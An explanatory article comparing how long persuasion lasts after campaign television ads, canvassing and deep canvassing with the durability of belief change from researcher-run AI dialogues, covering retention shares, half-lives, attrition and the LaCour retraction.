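# Why campaign persuasion fades and whether belief change from AI dialogues lasts

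## What does it mean for a persuasion effect to fade or to last?

Research on persuasion measures how much a message changes what people believe or prefer and, less often, how long the change lasts. Political scientists and psychologists do much of this work with experiments. They expose some people to a television advertisement, a canvasser's visit or a written argument, then compare them with people who were not exposed. A newer kind of message is the AI dialogue, a text conversation in which researchers have instructed a language model (a program that generates text, such as the models behind ChatGPT) to change a person's belief or attitude.

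The older and newer evidence differ on how long persuasion effects last. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, randomized about $2 million of advertising for a sitting governor. J-PAL, a research centre for randomized trials, describes the effects on voting preferences as strong but short-lived in its summary, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, reported that a conversation of about eight minutes with a language model lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the drop was still there two months later.

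In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan announced that the journal *Science* was alerting readers to inconsistent screening of participants and faults in the public dataset behind the second result. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data and a summary in which the effect is still about 20% and still remains after two months.

### The experiment and its two measurements

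*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized persuasion experiment. Participants rated how far they agreed with a stance on British policy, from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each person to one of several groups. Some talked with an AI that argued for the stance, some talked with a human who did the same, and the control group chatted with a language model about a non-political topic. Afterwards everyone rated the stance again.

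Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation, even in ways nobody measured, so any later difference between them comes from the conversation or from chance. The control group also shows changes unrelated to persuasion. For example, if researchers admit only people who rate a belief above 50, some will have given an unusually high answer that day and will give a lower one the next time, with or without a conversation.

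Suppose the treated group falls from 80 to 64 on the scale, while the control group falls from 80 to 79. The treated group has fallen by 16 points, or 20% of its starting level, but the effect of the treatment is the final gap between the two groups, which is 15 points. The 20% in accounts of the conspiracy experiment is also a share of the starting belief. The corresponding gap between groups was 16.8 points in the original figures for the first of its two studies. When the outcome is a vote, an effect of one point means one more voter in a hundred on the candidate's side.

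The immediate effect is the difference between the treated and control groups right after exposure. The follow-up effect is the same difference measured days, weeks or months later. The control group has to answer the later survey too, because opinion can move in the meantime for reasons that affect everyone. Comparing treated people only with their own earlier answers would count that movement as decay or persistence of the effect.

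Much of the research on AI persuasion takes only the first of these measurements. In the experiments that *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) surveys, researchers nearly always questioned people right after exposure and rarely followed up. Many successful replications can therefore establish that AI dialogues change people's views on the day without showing whether the change lasts.

### Retention share and half-life

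The retention share is the follow-up effect divided by the immediate effect. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months after the conversations and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They reported a retention share of 14%.

Both numbers in that fraction should come from the same people where possible. If a treatment moves a whole sample by 10 points but moves those who later return by only 6, a follow-up effect of 6 looks like a 40% loss even though the effect on the people who returned hasn't shrunk. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this by recalculating the immediate effect using only the conversations they could follow up. The 12.9 points is that recalculated effect; the effect in the full samples of their first two studies was 13.9 points.

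Researchers use "durable" loosely, and the retention share makes its meaning more precise. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study of British adults, found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after one month and called the change durable. Costello and colleagues meant that the effect was about as large at two months as on the first day, which is a much stronger claim. A follow-up effect that differs reliably from zero supports only the weaker claim. The 1.9-point follow-up effect in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues does differ reliably from zero, although about six-sevenths of the immediate effect had gone.

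A small initial effect becomes undetectable sooner than a large one, even if it fades no faster. In the same study, the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4. If 14% of it had lasted, as with the AI, about 1 point would have remained. The 95% interval around the follow-up effect, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −1.1 to 1.9, which includes both zero and 1 point. The study therefore doesn't show whether human persuasion faded faster than AI persuasion. The same caution applies to any campaign effect that starts at a few points and is later reported to have disappeared.

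Shares measured at different times are hard to compare: is 40% after a month better or worse than 60% after a week? The half-life offers a common unit. It is the time in which an effect falls by half, if it decays at a constant proportional rate. Under that assumption the share R left after a time t is

R = (1/2)^(t/H)

where H is the half-life. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

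H = t × ln 2 / ln(1/R)

For an effect that retains 40% after 30 days, ln 2 is 0.693 and ln(1/0.4) is 0.916, so H = 30 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about 23 days. The 60% after a week works out at about 9 days, so the first effect is the longer-lived one. Constant decay also fixes what should remain later on:

| Share left after 30 days | Half-life | Share left after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 197 days | 81% |
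| 70% | 58 days | 49% |
| 40% | 23 days | 16% |
| 10% | 9 days | 1% |

The assumption is strong, and the AI studies give reason to doubt it. The one-month shares of 36% and 42% in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* imply half-lives of roughly 20 and 24 days. With a half-life of 23 days, an effect of 12.9 points would halve about thirteen times in ten months and end below a hundredth of a point. Hackenburg and colleagues measured 1.9 points after a median of ten months, and even the lower end of their interval, 0.4, is far above what the formula predicts. Perhaps much of an effect fades quickly and the remainder persists. The two studies also differed in other ways, including most of the models, so the comparison is rough. A half-life calculated from a single follow-up is best read as a description of that interval and is a poor guide to what happens afterwards. The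 formula also gives no finite half-life when the follow-up effect equals the immediate one, and no meaningful half-life when the follow-up effect is larger, is zero or has changed sign.

### Why "no significant decay" is not "no decay"

A retention share is a ratio of two estimates, and both are uncertain. Researchers usually measure an estimate's uncertainty with the standard error, which is roughly how much the estimate would vary if they repeated the experiment with new samples. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

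Suppose an experiment finds an immediate effect of 10 points and, 30 days later, an effect of 4 points with a standard error of 2. The best estimate of the retention share is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval for the follow-up effect runs from 0.08 to 7.92 points. Even if the 10 is treated as exact, which understates the uncertainty, the data are compatible with a retention share of anywhere from about 1% to 79%, or a half-life of 4 to 89 days. The effect has clearly decayed, since 10 lies well outside the interval, but the data are too imprecise to show whether it has almost gone or is mostly intact.

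Now suppose fewer people return for the follow-up, so the standard error rises to 3.5 while the estimates stay at 10 and 4. The best estimate is still that 60% of the effect has gone, but the interval becomes −2.9 to 10.9 points. The researchers could accurately report no significant decay, because the interval includes 10, or no significant remaining effect, because it includes zero. A finding is "significant" in this sense when the data would be surprising if the true value were zero, and a small or noisy follow-up rarely produces such data.

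Eight experiments during the 2020 US election tested fact-checks, which are short texts that correct a false claim. The original report said that half of the initial effect on factual beliefs was still detectable after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* replaces that figure with 34%, with an interval from −7% to 76%, and withdraws the claim that the effect was detectable. The effect could still have lasted, since the interval is wide enough to include three-quarters of it surviving. The 34% is also an average. Of the six fact-checks measured that late, one had kept nearly all of its effect, and none of the other five had an effect distinguishable from zero. An average of about a third can therefore mean that every effect shrank by two-thirds, or that a few lasted while most faded.

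Good evidence that an effect lasts is a narrow interval around the change between the two measurements. Costello and colleagues originally reported that belief moved by 0.03 points between the end of the conversation and two months later, with an interval from −2.24 to 2.31. Because the immediate effect was 16.8 points, an interval this narrow would rule out all but a modest loss, provided the analysis and the sample are sound.

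### Belief, attitude and candidate preference

Studies of persuasion also differ in what they ask people, and "persuaded" can refer to at least three outcomes. The first is belief that a claim is true. In the conspiracy experiment, participants rated a statement from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), with 50 meaning uncertain. Evidence bears directly on such a belief, which can turn out to be wrong.

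An attitude is an evaluation of a policy or a group. Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes by asking people how much they agreed with policy stances. Researchers also use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a person or an institution. Attitudes can depend on values and loyalties as well as facts, so two people who accept the same facts may still disagree about a policy.

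The advertising experiment measured voters' preference between candidates. A voter can come to like one candidate more than before and still prefer the other. Opposing campaigns also try to reverse any gain from an advertisement, whereas in an ordinary AI experiment nobody spends the following weeks arguing against the AI's position.

A change in one outcome may not carry over to another. The fact-check experiments measured both factual beliefs and feelings towards the people and institutions that the claims concerned. According to the corrected figures in the *Errata*, fact-checks moved beliefs roughly thirteen times as far as they moved feelings, which shifted by 0.80 of a point. Effects that differ so much in size may also fade at different speeds. The Texas advertisements and the conspiracy dialogues differ in both medium and outcome, so comparing them cannot by itself show which of the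 two explains the difference in duration.

### Attrition and demand effects

Attrition is the loss of participants between the first measurement and a follow-up. It is called differential when it differs between treated and control groups. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the 4,055 people in their three studies of attitudes, so about three in ten were missing from the later figures. Losses this large don't bias the comparison if the same kinds of people drop out of every group. But if the people who skip the follow-up are those whom the conversation irritated, the effect among those who remain will look more lasting than it was.

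A demand effect is a shift in answers that comes from participants saying what they think the researchers want. It could inflate only the first measurement, which would look like fading. It could also recur each time the same researchers ask the same question, which would look like a lasting change of mind.

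## How fast do the effects of television fade?

Campaigns usually choose where and when to advertise based on how the race is going. A candidate may buy more airtime in a city because support there is already rising, so comparing opinion there before and after the advertisements would mix their effect with the existing trend. Measuring how fast the effect fades is even harder, because the campaign also chooses when to stop advertising.

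### The Texas experiment

Texas Governor Rick Perry faced a primary in March 2006, and his re-election campaign advertised for three weeks that January in 20 media markets (areas whose viewers receive the same local television stations). Gerber and colleagues sorted 18 of these markets into groups with similar populations and economies, then randomly chose the week each market's ads would start. Among markets that started in the same week, they also randomly chose how much airtime each would get. Radio ads followed a separate random schedule. The budget for television and radio together was about $2 million.

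The main television ad contained little argument. According to J-PAL, it showed sweeping landscapes, classrooms and doctors' offices while Perry said he was proud to be a Texan and mentioned the state's recent accomplishments.

Advertisers measure volume in gross rating points (GRPs). One hundred GRPs equal an average of one exposure per person in the market, so 1,000 GRPs in a week equal an average of ten, although some people see an ad far more often and others never see it. Interviewers telephoned about 1,000 voters a day to track opinion. They asked which candidate voters preferred but did not mention the ads, and they questioned voters again about five weeks later, just before the primary.

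Random timing makes decay measurable because markets reach the same calendar week with different histories. Suppose that market A is in its second week of ads, market B has just started at the same volume, and market C hasn't started. The gap between B and C gives the effect of current ads. If last week's ads still work, Perry should be doing better in A than in B. If A and B are level, last week's ads have left nothing behind. Statewide news reaches all three markets, and the random draw gives no reason to expect their voters to differ. In simplified form, the calculation is

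support = baseline + β₀ × (this week's GRPs) + β₁ × (last week's GRPs)

where β₀ is the effect in the week of airing and β₁ is what remains a week later. If nothing faded, the two would be equal.

The estimated effect of 1,000 gross rating points (GRPs) of advertising was 4.73 percentage points in the week the ads aired (β₀) and −0.17 points a week later (β₁). The share of the effect that remained after a week was therefore about −4%, or practically zero. J-PAL puts the gain at the maximum volume of advertising at about 6 points and reports that the effect had vanished before the primary. The radio ads had no significant effect at any stage.

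These estimates are less precise than you might expect from the number of interviews. A thousand interviews a day, spread evenly over 20 markets, come to about 350 per market per week, and a poll of 350 people has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Combining markets and weeks shrinks that error. But the researchers randomized only 18 markets, not individual voters, so a local event in one or two of them could shift the result. J-PAL gives no standard error for the −0.17, so we can't tell whether a point or two of the effect remained. The experiment is much stronger evidence that the effect shrank greatly within a week than that it disappeared.

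### Decay by the day in ordinary campaigns

Because the Texas estimates compare whole weeks, they can't distinguish an effect that vanishes overnight from one that fades over four or five days. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) pointed this out in *How Quickly We Forget* and tried to measure the fading more finely in two ordinary election seasons. For the 2000 presidential race, they used telephone interviews with about 12,000 people between 1 September and Election Day, and records of advertising in the 75 largest media markets. For 2006, they used an internet survey of 3,002 people in nine markets across five states with races for governor, the Senate and the House of Representatives.

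Both surveys questioned different people each day, so the researchers could match each person's preference to the ads that had run in that person's market up to that day. They counted one candidate's lead over the other in ad viewings, since equal volumes on both sides largely cancel out. In the presidential race, ads from the day of the interview had about 38 times as much effect per viewing as ads from the previous six weeks. The researchers took the 7% of people who said they watched no television news to be very light television viewers, and the ads had no detectable effect on them, as one would expect if the ads themselves caused the shifts in preference.

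To describe the decline, Hill and colleagues fitted several curves that psychologists use for forgetting. The exponential curve has a fixed half-life, which they estimated at 11 days for presidential ads. The power curve falls steeply and then flattens. If t is the number of days since an ad ran, it can be written as

share left = (1 + t)^(−d)

where a larger d means faster decay. Their estimate of d for the presidential race was 0.62, which gives a first halving after about two days. For the 2006 races they put the half-life at one to two days. The table works out what these estimates imply; its last column uses the slower end of the 2006 range.

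| Days since the ad | 2000 presidential, exponential | 2000 presidential, power | 2006 races, two-day half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 65% | 71% |
| 3 | 83% | 42% | 35% |
| 7 | 64% | 28% | 9% |
| 14 | 41% | 19% | 1% |
| 42 | 7% | 10% | under 1% |

The two presidential curves come from the same data but differ widely over the first two weeks, then nearly meet by six weeks. In a third curve, the Weibull, 80% of the effect is gone after three days. Hill and colleagues preferred the power and Weibull curves, which fitted slightly better and agreed with a cruder comparison of ads from different periods, in which the effect fell fast and then levelled off. The half-life of about four days that they quote for the presidential race lies between the estimates from the individual curves. A single half-life describes this pattern as poorly as it described the AI follow-ups. Hill and colleagues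 suggested that most viewers judge candidates from whatever they remember, while a few keep a running tally, so the ad's effect on them lasts longer.

The share of an ad's effect that remains after six weeks is very uncertain. The fitted curves suggest 5% to 10%, but this is a best guess. The estimate of 0.62 has a standard error of 0.29, and the resulting 95% interval, taken alone, is consistent with anything from about 1% to about 80% remaining. The data do show that recent ads have much more effect than older ones, and that older ones still have some.

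Hill and colleagues found no sign of an effect beyond about five days in the 2006 races, but few of those races had much early advertising, so a lasting effect would have been hard to detect. They also ran their models on the 2012 presidential election and found a half-life of about three days, though the smaller sample made that estimate imprecise.

The small part of each ad's effect that lasts can add up if a campaign keeps advertising. Hill and colleagues simulated a race in which the average household sees one candidate's ads twice a day for six weeks and the other's once a day. A single day of that advantage had an effect of about half a point that day in a presidential race, compared with 2.5 points in the 2006 races. Yet the total effects by Election Day were similar, at 2.9 points (standard error 1.14) in the presidential race and 2.6 points (standard error 1.30) in the 2006 races.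 In the presidential race, about half of the surviving effect came from the last week of advertising and half from the five weeks before it.

Their model also helps interpret the near-zero result in Texas. It predicts that a week of advertising at the Texas volume would have an effect of about 8 points (standard error 2.4), and that about half of it would remain the day after the ads stopped. If the effect kept halving every day, it would average only about 1 point over the following week, which a poll that pools the whole week could easily miss. So the Texas result is compatible with an effect that lasted several days after the ads stopped.

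A randomized experiment in Texas showed that advertising produced a gain that had nearly disappeared a week later. The estimates of how quickly effects fade within the week and how much remains after six weeks rely instead on differences in advertising that the campaigns chose. Hill and colleagues adjusted for lasting differences between markets, for national swings from week to week and, in the presidential race, for local campaigning in the last two weeks. They also repeated the presidential analysis in states that neither side was contesting, where people saw ads only because they spilled over from neighbouring markets. The results were similar but less precise.

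These checks give stronger support to the finding that the effect fades quickly than to the finding that part of it lasts. Another influence could create a false appearance of fast decay only if it rose and fell with the advertising day by day, including the weekend lulls. But an effect could falsely appear to last if a campaign simply advertised early in places where its support was already growing slowly. The adjustments would account for much of that, but not for a gradual local trend.

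### Ads about issues, and a fact that viewers remembered

In *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves*, Kalla and Broockman (2022) used a randomized experiment to measure how the effects of television ads fade over days. They randomly assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of interest-group television ads about either immigration or discrimination against transgender people, so each group could serve as the comparison for the other. They also randomized whether each voter would be surveyed while the ads were running, one day after they stopped or three days after. The surveys appeared unrelated to the ads, which reduces the risk of demand effects.

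Three of the four ads did little to change opinion. The fourth changed it while on the air, but the effect was gone within a day. Because the survey dates were random, the drop is hard to attribute to differences in who answered.

Only one of the four ads had enough effect to show how quickly it faded. Its rate of decay agrees with the shortest half-lives that Hill and colleagues found, and extends the pattern of rapid decay from views of candidates to policy attitudes.

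Voters recalled seeing the ads and remembered a fact from one of them, so forgetting the ads can't fully explain why they stopped persuading. That voters kept the fact after the persuasion faded also fits the distinction between belief and attitude. But the last survey came only three days after the ads ended, and one fact from one ad is weak evidence about whether beliefs from television generally last for weeks.

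### A month of CNN

Ten viewings of a thirty-second ad add up to five minutes of television. Watching much more might have a more lasting effect. In September 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic and a presidential campaign, Broockman and Kalla paid regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News to watch its rival CNN instead. They report the experiment in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025).

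According to CJR (2022), the *Columbia Journalism Review*, the researchers looked for registered voters who watched Fox regularly and CNN for less than 30 minutes a month. The participants reported watching about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% identified as Republicans. There were 763 participants (Fortune, 2022), and more than 300 were put in the group that switched to CNN. The researchers paid members of this group $15 an hour and regularly quizzed them on what the programmes had covered. Members watched nearly six hours of CNN a week on average, or roughly 25 hours over a month, which is hundreds of times the exposure from a week of heavy campaign advertising.

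The switch changed what viewers knew and moderated their attitudes, even though nearly all of them were committed to one party. Broockman and Kalla attributed part of this to what they call partisan coverage filtering. Networks report information selectively, according to whether it helps their own side, as Picot summarizes the idea in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. Fox viewers who switched could therefore learn things their usual channel had left out.

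The changes did not last, even after a month of sustained exposure. Broockman told The College Fix, a conservative news site about universities, that participants went back to Fox and to their earlier political beliefs once the payments stopped.

The reversal doesn't cleanly measure decay, though, because these viewers went back to some 14 hours a week of a channel that had helped form their earlier opinions. Their new views may have faded by themselves, or watching Fox again may have reversed them. Separating these explanations would require a third group that gave up CNN without going back to Fox, and such a group would be hard to recruit. According to PolitiFact, Broockman says partisan media are powerful partly because their audiences don't want to watch the alternatives.

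Hill and colleagues similarly argue that a steady flow of advertising can hold an opinion in place for years even if each message's effect fades quickly. This could explain why the Fox viewers' original beliefs were stable and their new ones fragile, since the messages supporting the original beliefs continued while those supporting the new ones stopped.

### Effects on election results

Even an effect that lasts only a day can decide an election if the ads run just before the vote. To test this, Hill and colleagues used county voting returns from the 2000 presidential election in place of survey answers. Per viewing, ads from the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect on the vote as ads from the 42 days before that. The surveys had shown a similar difference between ads from the day of the interview and older ones. The short-lived preferences people report in surveys therefore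 seem to carry over into their votes. This evidence is also observational, and because each market had only one election result, the researchers could not remove lasting differences between markets as they had with the surveys.

*Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) makes a better comparison, between neighbouring counties in the same state that belong to different media markets. American broadcasting rules assign each county to a market, and campaigns buy advertising for a whole market at a time, so these neighbours can receive very different amounts of it. Campaigns are unlikely to plan their purchases around a few counties at a market's edge. Across the presidential elections of 2004 to 2012, Spenkuch and Toniatti linked advertising to the mix of Democrats and Republicans who voted, but found no significant effect on overall turnout. If ads work by drawing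 one side's supporters to the polls, a survey that measures only which candidate people prefer will miss part of the ads' effect.

Border comparisons over a longer period show small but detectable effects on vote shares. In presidential elections from 2000 to 2016, a lead of 100 airings in the last two months raised a candidate's vote share by about 0.02 percentage points. Depending on which counties are compared, the same lead added 0.04 to 0.06 points in Senate elections, 0.08 to 0.09 in House elections and more than 0.3 in elections for state treasurer. Advertising had no consistent link in those data to which party's supporters turned out, so it more likely worked by changing voters' preferences. Voters know less about candidates for lower offices, so ads can change their minds more easily.

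These studies are evidence that television advertising has some effect on the vote, but that effect could still fade quickly. The studies measure the combined effect of two months of advertising that continues almost until the vote. That total would look the same whether every ad had a small permanent effect or only the last week's ads mattered.

Election returns imply a much higher cost per vote than the Texas figures do. J-PAL divides about $3 million for a week of maximum advertising by 700,000 shifted voters to get less than $5 each. The returns imply about $125 per vote in races for governor and about $365 in presidential races. J-PAL's figure includes everyone in a large electorate whose stated preference moves while the ads are on, whereas the estimates from returns are based on ballots cast. Fading could account for part of the gap, but the elections also differed in kind and in how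 strongly the other side was campaigning.

Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomized Facebook and Instagram ads by ZIP code in Florida's 2018 elections. People saw the ads more than 1.1 million times, and the estimated effect on the Democratic vote share was −0.04 percentage points (standard error 0.85, 95% interval about −1.7 to 1.6). The interval excludes an effect as large as the one in Texas, but effects of the size found in the border comparisons are well within it.

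### When to advertise

If effects fade within days, money spent late should win more votes than money spent early. With a two-day half-life, an ad shown the day before an election keeps about 70% of its effect when people vote, and one shown a week before keeps about 9%. The presidential power curve gives 65% and 28%, so early ads lose much less of their effect. In both cases, each further viewing on the same day adds less than the one before, which is a reason to spread the final ads over several days. Where people vote early, the deadline for advertising comes sooner.

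Hill and colleagues advised candidates with little money in lower-level races to save it for the end, even if opponents dominate the earlier weeks. In a 2006 U.S. House race in Ohio, Deborah Pryce led in advertising during the final week and won by less than one point. They estimate that her advertising lead produced a swing of 2.2 points, but the standard error is 1.1, so the true swing could have been close to zero. They also cite Meg Whitman, who outspent Jerry Brown by $140 million to $25 million in the 2010 race for governor of California. Her summer advertising kept her ahead until mid-September, but she lost soundly after Brown began to spend. Rapid decay would lead us to expect this sequence, though one election can't show why she lost.

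According to Washington Monthly, the Perry campaign's 2006 experiments greatly changed how his strategist, Dave Carney, divided the candidate's time and the campaign's money in 2010.

Campaigns still have reasons to advertise early. Hill and colleagues mention impressing donors and journalists and deterring rivals from entering the race. Canen and Martin, in *How Campaign Ads Stimulate Political Interest*, raise the possibility that early ads also change what voters go on to learn. The information an ad prompts people to seek could then keep shaping their choice after the ad's direct effect has vanished. Ads may also work differently alongside other campaigning. Shaw, Blunt and Seaborn, in *Testing Overall and Synergistic Campaign Effects in a Partisan Statewide Election*, ran a large field experiment during the 2014 race for governor of Texas and reported that some effects of combining several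 kinds of outreach lasted.

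## How long do the effects of canvassing last?

Canvassing has some advantages over television advertising, since the voter has to reply and the canvasser can be sure the voter heard the message. It is also more like an AI dialogue. If conversation alone made persuasion last, the effects of canvassing should outlive those of ads.

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled the evidence on how campaigns affect Americans' choice of candidate. They started with 40 earlier studies of mail, telephone calls, canvassing, leaflets, online ads and television, most of them randomized experiments on voters during real campaigns. They added nine studies of door-to-door canvassing by the organization Working America in 2015 and 2016, seven of them randomized.

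### Contact that never worked and contact that faded

In the earlier studies, contact during the two months before a general election moved the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one voter in 800. For personal contact alone, with the new studies included, the average was 0.58 points (interval −0.50 to 1.66).

Working America's canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and whom they planned to vote for, then compared the candidates' records on that issue. Poor canvassing probably doesn't explain the weak results, since the same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia.

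An average effect near zero could mean that contact never worked, or that it worked and then faded. To tell which, researchers have to measure the effect of the same contact at least twice. Kalla and Broockman found four studies that detected an effect from early contact and measured it again later. Three of them also tested the same kind of contact closer to the election. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

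| Campaign | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Late contact, measured soon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Television, Rick Perry in Texas | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature, 2015 | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | not tested |

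In Ohio, canvassers spoke to voters in late August and early September 2016. The Democratic Senate candidate gained 5.9 points at first, but the gain had disappeared by election day. When Working America canvassed in the final weeks of the campaign, it had no detectable effect on the Senate race, even immediately afterward. The late Ohio figure is weaker evidence than the early ones because it comes from tracking voters canvassers reached and voters they didn't, and voters weren't randomly assigned to those two groups.

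The follow-up estimates are imprecise. Averaging the two canvassing studies, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a follow-up effect of 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from about −3.7 to 5.1. The immediate effect was nearly 6 points, so most of it could have lasted. Adding the mail and television studies lowers the average to −0.1 and narrows the interval to about −2.2 to 1.9, which makes substantial fading much more likely. But the study of the Texas ads has over half the weight in that average, and its follow-up came only a week later.

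Some of the apparent fading in Ohio may also be due to chance. The same August conversations had little effect on the presidential race, and canvassing in June had little effect on the Senate race. The three early estimates average about 2 points, with an interval that includes zero. The largest of several noisy estimates is probably too high, so a second measurement will tend to be lower even if the true effect hasn't changed.

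Across all the studies of early contact, the immediate effect averaged 2.1 points (interval −0.2 to 4.5). Seven of the eleven estimates come from the 2014 Texas experiment by Shaw, Blunt and Seaborn. Without those seven, the average is 3.2 points (1.3 to 5.0). Early contact therefore seems to work in some campaigns, but less reliably than it appears from the table, which includes only successes.

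### Why the calendar may matter more than the delay

Kalla and Broockman explain the pattern by arguing that early in a campaign, a canvasser can tell voters something new or draw attention to an issue they weren't thinking about. By November, the news and both campaigns have already done this, and most voters have settled on their usual party. On this account, an early effect disappears more because voters hear rival messages and return to their usual party than because time passes.

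Elections where voters can't rely on party labels fit this account fairly well. In votes on ballot measures, campaign contact had an average effect of 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0). In primaries the average was 4.5 points, though the interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4. Canvassers in Philadelphia visited voters about six weeks before the primary, and their 11-point effect was still an estimated 9 points in the last week of the campaign. The interval for that later estimate runs from about −5 to 23, so it is only weak evidence that the effects of ordinary canvassing can last.

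A few campaigns did persuade people close to a general election by choosing carefully whom to contact. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its position, many of whom did not know that the Republican senator often disagreed with them. The mailing shifted the vote by 3.9 points (1.2 to 6.6). In 2016, Working America used early experiments to find responsive voters. In North Carolina, a flyer attacking the governor over a law on transgender people's use of bathrooms seemed to win over Black voters and put off white voters, so the organization dropped many white voters from its lists.

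In *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (2017), a short brief, Kalla and Broockman report that this kind of targeting gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race. They add that these voters remained persuadable until election day. This means new contact still worked on them, but it doesn't show that earlier conversations had lasting effects. They also warn that the few successes near an election could be flukes.

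### What happens in a deep-canvassing conversation

Deep canvassing is a longer conversation in which a canvasser and a voter exchange personal stories without judgment. According to Scientific American, the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed it after losing the campaign against Proposition 8, a California ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage. Deep canvassers usually try to change attitudes towards a group of people or a policy that affects them, rather than support for a candidate.

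Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, describe a version about unauthorized immigrants:

1. The canvasser knocks unannounced, confirms the voter's name and asks for the voter's opinion on a policy, along with the considerations on each side.
2. They talk about immigrants they know. The canvasser tells a story about one of them, or about the canvasser's own life if he or she is an immigrant.
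3. The canvasser asks about a time when someone showed the voter compassion. The canvasser listens with interest and doesn't criticize, even if the voter says something hostile.
4. Further questions encourage the voter to work out what these stories imply for immigrants and to say it aloud.
5. Only then does the canvasser correct common misconceptions and explain why he or she supports the policy.
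6. The canvasser asks whether the conversation changed the voter's mind, and why.

The method draws on the idea that people resist persuasion when changing their minds would mean admitting a mistake or feeling manipulated. A story is harder to argue with than a claim, and voters have less need to defend themselves when the canvasser listens without condemning them. Voters may also find a conclusion easier to accept if they reach it themselves.

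### A retracted claim and the Miami experiment

In December 2014 Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported in *Science* that a conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser greatly improved feelings towards gay people, and that the improvement lasted more than a year. Broockman and Kalla began planning a study to build on it. When they launched a pilot in May 2015, far fewer people answered their survey than LaCour had reported for his. They contacted the survey firm they believed he had used, which said it had never heard of the project.

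Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015) then described the problems with the data in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*. Answers at the start of the study matched those in a national survey from 2012, although LaCour had supposedly recruited his participants in Los Angeles County. People's ratings of gay people were also far too stable from one survey to the next, and the small changes followed a perfect bell curve. Someone could have produced nearly all of these patterns by copying the national survey and adding random noise for each follow-up.

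Green asked *Science* to retract the paper. McNutt announced in *Editorial retraction* (2015) that the journal was doing so because LaCour had misrepresented the payments to participants and the study's funding, and had not produced the original survey data. LaCour did not agree to the retraction.

Broockman and Kalla (2016) continued with their own experiment in Miami, on attitudes towards transgender people. They invited 68,378 registered voters by post to take an online survey that appeared unrelated to canvassing, and 1,825 (2.7%) completed it. LaCour had claimed a response rate of more than 12%. The researchers randomly assigned households to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. Fifty-six canvassers then went door to door, and 501 people across the two groups answered.

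The conversation about transgender people lasted around 10 minutes. Canvassers explained that voters might have to decide whether to repeal a local law protecting transgender people from discrimination. They showed a video with arguments on both sides, then asked voters about a time when others had judged them for being different. Follow-up surveys began three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later, and 385 of the 501 people answered the last one.

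People who had discussed transgender people rated them about 10 points more warmly on the feeling thermometer than people who had discussed recycling. They were also more accepting on an index of several questions in all four surveys. Broockman and Kalla caution against comparing the exact figures between surveys, because the respondents and the makeup of the index changed slightly each time. Their results are better evidence that an effect remained after three months than of how much of it had faded.

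The evidence on support for the anti-discrimination law is less clear. The groups didn't differ after three days or three weeks. The researchers suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know what "transgender" meant, so they added a definition from the six-week survey onwards and registered the change before collecting the answers. In that survey, support was 0.36 points higher in the treated group on a seven-point scale. At three months the gap was 0.30 points, and a standard 95% interval would just reach zero. The earlier surveys used different wording, so they can't show how fast this effect faded.

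In the six-week survey, everyone also watched an advertisement attacking laws of this kind. Support dropped in both groups, but the gap between them remained. By three months, support in both groups had returned to its earlier level, which suggests that the ad's effect had faded while the conversation's had not. Because every group saw the ad, though, the evidence that its effect faded is weaker than the evidence that the gap lasted.

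Broockman and Kalla published the data and code from their Miami experiment, so anyone can check it with the tests that exposed LaCour's data. They also named their funder, reported how many people remained at each stage, and registered their analysis plan before comparing the two groups. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) presented the new experiment as a sign that the retracted claim had been correct. The experiment does support the general idea that a short conversation can have a lasting effect, but it concerned a different group and followed people for three months, so it can't confirm LaCour's figures.

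### Testing the method on other voters

Kalla and Broockman ran three more experiments to learn whether the method would work for less experienced organizations and which parts of it matter. They again compared each treatment with a conversation about something else. For the experiment on immigration, canvassers reached 2,374 people at their doors in Tennessee and California in 2018. For the two experiments on attitudes towards transgender people, they reached 1,858 people at their doors and 2,637 by telephone in four other states in 2016. These totals include the comparison groups.

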